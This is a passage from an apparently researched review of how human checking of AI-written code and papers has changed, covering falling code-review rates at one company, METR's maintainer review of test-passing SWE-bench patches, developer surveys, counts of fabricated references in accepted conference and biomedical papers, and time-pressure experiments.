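The share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. Over the same period, the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The table converts the human review shares into counts. These counts are approximate because the starting shares and starting volume may not come from exactly the same months.

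| | For every 100 changes before | Same period length, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All changes | 100 | 310 |
| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| A person reviewed it without commenting | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |

People commented on more changes than before, but the number that nobody reviewed rose about ninefold. The median reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment as before. Reviewers seem to have had a fixed amount of time for careful review and approved the rest without it. But some may have read the code and had nothing to add because the AI reviewer had already pointed out the problems.

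AI-written changes took about 20% longer to go from first human review to being merged into the program than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month. This time includes nights and other waiting, so it doesn't show that reviewers spent longer reading the code. Reviewers wrote about 9% more comments on AI-written changes. AI-written changes were also about as likely to be reviewed as other changes, so the decline in human review doesn't seem to come from people giving AI-written code less review than other code.

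Careful review did not return to its earlier speed. Before the increase, 90% of the changes that received a human comment were finished within about 63 hours. That figure peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 hours in 2026. The company shortened its overall times by letting more changes skip human review, and late in the period it began approving some automatically.

### Why a steady revert rate is weak evidence

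He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although it drifted down from 91% to 85%. Reverts, which are changes that undo earlier ones, fell slightly as a share of all changes. This doesn't necessarily mean that fewer flaws got past review, because a revert also requires somebody to notice the flaw and decide to undo the change instead of repairing it. The invented numbers below show three ways to get the same revert rate.

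| Per 1,000 changes | Careful review | Weaker review, flaws go unnoticed | Weaker review, better code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed changes written | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| Caught in review | 60 | 20 | 10 |
| Flawed changes merged | 40 | 80 | 40 |
| Noticed later and reverted | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Flaws still in the program | 20 | 60 | 20 |

The revert rate is 2% in every column, but in the middle one, three times as many flaws remain in the program. That is plausible because people are less likely to notice flaws later in code they haven't read. Vulnerabilities are especially easy to overlook because the program still works.

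Developers may also have repaired flaws instead of reverting them. He and colleagues estimate that bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times with AI use at the April 2026 level, compared with 1.8 times for all changes. They couldn't tell whether the extra fixes dealt with old bugs or new ones.

The study did check whether developers went back to fix their AI-written code. Within a week of merging an AI-written change, they were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository (the store of a project's code) than after other changes. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature, which suggests they were just busier. The estimated difference between the two effects was 0.3 points (p = 0.78). This test misses bugs that a colleague fixed and bugs that surfaced months later.

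The researchers seem right to conclude that quality didn't suddenly drop, but that they can't rule out some harm. The study also covers only one company, which has no limit on its spending on AI tools, and other companies may have changed their review process less.

### Other records of code review

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers repositories from 224 organisations, mostly AI developers. People other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of the changes with no trace of AI. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for changes with traces of AI.

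The gap in review between changes made with and without AI disappears when the analysis weights each contributor equally. This is probably because a few very productive people account for many of the unreviewed AI changes, while the typical contributor gets about as much review with AI as without it. However, human comments per thousand lines have declined, which could mean that reviewers pay less attention to each line.

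Studies of open-source projects differ on how closely people review AI-written changes. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that projects closed most changes co-written by a person and an AI without explicit review. Contributors with no ownership of the code got these changes approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members did. The pattern was the opposite for changes written by people alone. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that agents' changes merged faster on average than human ones, but that changes from four of the five agents drew more comments.

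The faster merging seems to conflict with the 20% delay that He and colleagues found at one company. But they compared changes of similar size by the same author, while people may give agents smaller, better-defined tasks, which are quicker to review.

### Patches that passed the tests

If people review less, companies depend more on automated tests. In *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, checked what such tests miss. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real problems from open-source projects. An AI writes a patch for each problem, and automated tests check whether the patch works.

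METR recruited four active maintainers (the people who decide what goes into a project) from three of these projects. They reviewed 296 patches written by five AI models and 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted years earlier. Nearly all of the AI patches had passed the tests. The maintainers didn't know which patches came from an AI.

The maintainers would have merged only about 68% of the human patches, even though the projects had merged all of them. METR therefore reported the AI results relative to this baseline. For example, if maintainers accepted 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted score would be 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests.

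With 47 patches, the 95% interval for the human baseline runs from about 54% to 80%. METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty. An acceptance rate of 34% would give an adjusted score of 63% at the low end of that interval and 43% at the high end.

The maintainers gave three main reasons for turning patches down:

- **Core functionality.** The patch had bugs or didn't solve the problem.
- **Breaking other code.** The patch solved the problem but damaged something else in the project.
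- **Code quality.** The patch was too long, for example, or ignored the project's standards.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed more tests than its predecessor, but maintainers also found functional errors in more of its test-passing patches. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality.

A rejection therefore doesn't always mean the maintainer found a bug. The maintainers rated the human patches as 90% of the way to mergeable on average, so some of the disagreement was about finishing touches.

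The models had a single attempt, while human developers usually revise their work after feedback, which put the AI at a disadvantage. But METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which helped the AI. The newest model in the study dates from 2025, so current ones may do better. Still, a company whose reviewers approved whatever passed the tests would merge patches like those the maintainers rejected for broken functionality.

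### What developers say about checking AI code

Kudriavtseva, Hotak and Gadyatskaya (2025), in *My Code Is Less Secure with Gen AI*, surveyed 105 people who write software, about half of whom didn't call themselves professional developers. About a quarter were confident in AI-generated code. 61% said they were more cautious about putting it into use than they were with their own code. 44% agreed that they spent more time on security reviews for AI-generated code than for their own, and 20% disagreed.

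The survey ran from May to July 2024, before coding agents were common. A 2026 Stack Overflow survey that He and colleagues cite found that more than 70% of developers now use AI every day. Developers' habits may have changed as much as their tools have since 2024.

The survey asked people about code they had generated themselves, while He's records show what colleagues did with such code afterwards. That difference could explain why these answers seem to conflict with the records from He's company, where the share of changes with a written human comment nearly halved. A developer might read AI code carefully before proposing it, and a review log wouldn't record that. AI-written changes at He's company took slightly less time to get from the first saved version to a pull request, which suggests that authors didn't spend long checking them, though they could have done so before saving anything.

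Direct observation is more useful here, and it supports the less flattering account. When Bappy and colleagues watched 14 professionals use a coding agent, most accepted its code without looking for security problems. Some developers don't claim to read the code at all. *Vibe Coding* (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues, 2026) describes one who runs about a hundred agents on a single project without reading what they write.

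Experienced people in the survey were more worried about writing secure code with AI. Of those with more than ten years' experience, 70% rated themselves advanced at writing secure code without AI, but only 10% did with it. Among students, the share rose from 0% without AI to 23% with it. These are self-ratings, so they may show only that experienced developers know more about what can go wrong. The worry didn't clearly lead to more checking, since 39% of senior developers said they spent more time on security reviews of AI code, compared with 47% of juniors.

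### Fabricated references in accepted papers

Language models sometimes cite papers that don't exist. Someone who knows nothing about the subject can check for these fabricated references, which isn't true of most other flaws. Researchers can also search thousands of papers for fabricated references at once.

The first widely reported count of fabricated references came from GPTZero, a company that sells AI detection. It scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, and its staff checked the references its software flagged. They reported 100 fabricated references in 53 papers, and each of those papers had passed three to five reviewers. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) classified these 100 references but took GPTZero's list as given, so it doesn't independently confirm the count.

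In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) counted fabricated references in papers from three language-processing conferences. They extracted about 740,000 references from 17,842 papers published in 2024 and 2025. Their software selected references that mentioned certain sources, such as the field's archive, and flagged those whose titles it couldn't find in several databases. The researchers then looked up the flagged references by hand and counted one as fabricated only if they found no such paper or if at least two important details were wrong.

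The software flagged 2,950 papers, and the researchers confirmed a fabricated reference in 295 of them. The other 90% were false alarms, mostly because the software had misread a reference or failed to match a real title. If the unconfirmed papers were all sound, the software flagged about 15% of sound papers (2,655 of 17,547). The researchers confirmed a fabricated reference in 5% of papers with one flagged reference and 77% of papers with four or more.

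*Testing Our Foundations* (2026) found the same problem in computing education research, where most suspicious references were real papers with wrong details or ordinary citation errors. It would be unfair to accuse authors based on software alone.

A study by Topaz and colleagues in *The Lancet* found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 biomedical papers, according to *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026).

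| Papers | Share with a fabricated reference |
|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2025, GPTZero's count | 1.1% of papers scanned |
| Three language-processing conferences, 2024 | 0.3% |
| The same three conferences, 2025 | 2.6% |
| EMNLP 2025, the latest of them | 3.7% |
| SIGCSE TS 2026, computing education | 2.3% |
| Biomedical papers, 2023 | 0.04% (1 in 2,828) |
| Biomedical papers, 2025 | 0.2% (1 in 458) |
| Biomedical papers, early 2026 | 0.4% (1 in 277) |

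GPTZero has a commercial interest in finding many fabrications, but its figure is lower than the academic researchers' figure for EMNLP. This makes gross exaggeration less likely, though it doesn't validate GPTZero's count, because the fields and methods differ.

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many fabricated references language models added to papers, without judging references individually. The researchers measured how many of 111 million references matched no known work, then subtracted the share that had failed to match before language models were widely used. They estimated that models added about 147,000 fabricated references in 2025 across four large collections of papers.

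By Zhao's estimate, the share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose by 2 percentage points or more in every collection, including one of peer-reviewed biomedical papers. That is around ten times the 2025 figure from Topaz and colleagues. Their method relied on identifiers such as DOIs and on manual checks, so it probably missed many fabrications. Zhao's estimate could be too high if ordinary citation errors have also become more common. The studies agree that fabricated references are increasing quickly.

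### What a missed reference says about the reviewers

Looking up a reference takes perhaps a minute and no special skill, so many reviewers who missed a fabricated one probably didn't check any, though the counts don't prove this.

In the language-processing papers, the median reference list had 39 entries. At a minute each, checking all of them would take 39 minutes per paper, and reviewers often have three or four papers. Someone in a hurry might check only a few. If one reference out of 39 is fabricated, a reviewer who checks five at random has a 13% chance of finding it. Four reviewers who each do this independently have a combined chance of

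1 − (34/39)^4 ≈ 42%

Even if every reviewer had checked five references, a paper with one fabricated reference would get through review more often than not. Of the affected papers at NeurIPS, 92% had only one or two fabrications. A missed fabrication means that nobody successfully checked that reference.

A quick check can also fail. Ansari classified four of the NeurIPS references mainly as "identifier hijacking", in which the link leads to a real paper with a different title and authors. Another 29 had this as a secondary feature. A reviewer who clicked the link and saw a paper might have been satisfied. Sakai and colleagues found a non-existent paper listed in Google Scholar. Other fabrications could be spotted without a search, such as a NeurIPS reference whose author was "Firstname Lastname".

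Reviewers may also have caught fabrications that these counts leave out. ACL says its reviewers found many non-existent references in 2026 and that it rejected those submissions. The ones in its accepted papers were found only in a final check, by software and then human experts. Counting only accepted papers therefore makes reviewers look worse than they are. Authors can also add fabricated references after review, or fail to remove ones that a reviewer reported.

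Zhao and colleagues come closer to measuring how many fabricated references peer review removes. They traced 2,241 biology preprints with unmatched references to the versions that journals later published, and estimated that 85.3% of the fabricated references were still there. Peer review removed at most the other 14.7%, since authors may have corrected some of those themselves. The estimate excludes preprints that journals rejected, but it suggests that most journals don't check references reliably.

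Asking reviewers to look for flaws may not be enough. The NeurIPS board told *Fortune*, in a statement quoted by the forum user gcr, that reviewers in 2025 "were instructed to flag hallucinations". The security experiments found large benefits from a similar instruction, but those reviewers had only one short piece of code to review. Nobody has published how many fabrications the NeurIPS reviewers flagged, so the instruction may have helped even if reviewers missed the fabrications in these 53 papers.

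In some cases, people may have done little checking. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that the machine-learning conference ICML rejected 497 papers because 398 reviewers connected with them had broken its rules on using language models. These violations don't show how much of each review a person wrote.

A fabricated reference is also weak evidence about the quality of the rest of the paper, whose experiments may be sound. It suggests that the authors checked their work carelessly and that the review process accepts references without verifying them. The same reviewers might still catch a wrong equation, since they may well consider equations more worth their time.

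### Experiments on time and workload

Reviewers at He's company had twice as many changes to handle, and conference reviewers complain of too many papers. People with less time presumably miss more flaws, but there is little experimental evidence about how many more.

The closest experiments are on related tasks and predate AI coding tools. *Time Pressure in Software Engineering* (2019) reviews two of them. In one, Mäntylä and colleagues had people look for defects in software requirements. Those under time pressure found fewer, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.342). In the other, Mäntylä and Itkonen had people test software by hand, and time pressure clearly reduced the number of defects found (p < 0.001). In both experiments, people under time pressure found significantly more defects per hour.

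These results are compatible. Suppose a reviewer finds 6 of 10 flaws in an hour but only 4 in half an hour. The shorter review finds 8 flaws per hour instead of 6, but misses 6 flaws instead of 4. A company that measures flaws found per hour would see an improvement while more flaws reached its users.

If the company used the saved half hour for a second reviewer, the two together would find 64% of the flaws (1 − 0.6²), slightly more than one person would find in an hour. In practice their findings would overlap, so one longer review could catch more of the hard flaws.

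Neither experiment tested code review or peer review, and p-values don't measure how large the effects were. Wen's experiment with time-limited evaluators didn't compare different limits. *Reviewing Literature on Time Pressure in Software Engineering and Related Professions* (2017) lists two hypotheses to test: time pressure causes more errors in complex tasks, and it affects experienced workers less. Neither has been tested on people reviewing AI-written code.

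The evidence on code review is mostly correlational. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites research linking large changes to missed defects, and long queues to delays. But large changes also tend to involve harder problems and contain more code that could have bugs. Recorded review times are confounded too, because reviewers spend longer on code that looks suspicious. At He's company, the workload rose while the company was adopting new AI models, automated reviews and automatic approvals, so it is unclear which of these made human comments rarer.

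False alarms also add to the workload. Michels and colleagues report that Daniel Stenberg, creator of the widely used program curl, ended its six-year-old reward program for vulnerability reports because poor AI-generated reports were overwhelming the maintainers.

Comparing reviewers' workloads alone can be misleading. Reviewers had an average of 3.9 papers each in the round that fed ACL 2025 and 3.2 in the round that fed EMNLP 2025. Yet Sakai and colleagues found fabricated references in only 1.0% of ACL's main and "Findings" (second-tier) papers, compared with 3.3% of EMNLP's. The EMNLP round took place three months later, and authors had probably started using AI more in the meantime. The lighter workload may still have helped EMNLP's reviewers, but we can't tell without knowing how many fabrications each group had in front of them.
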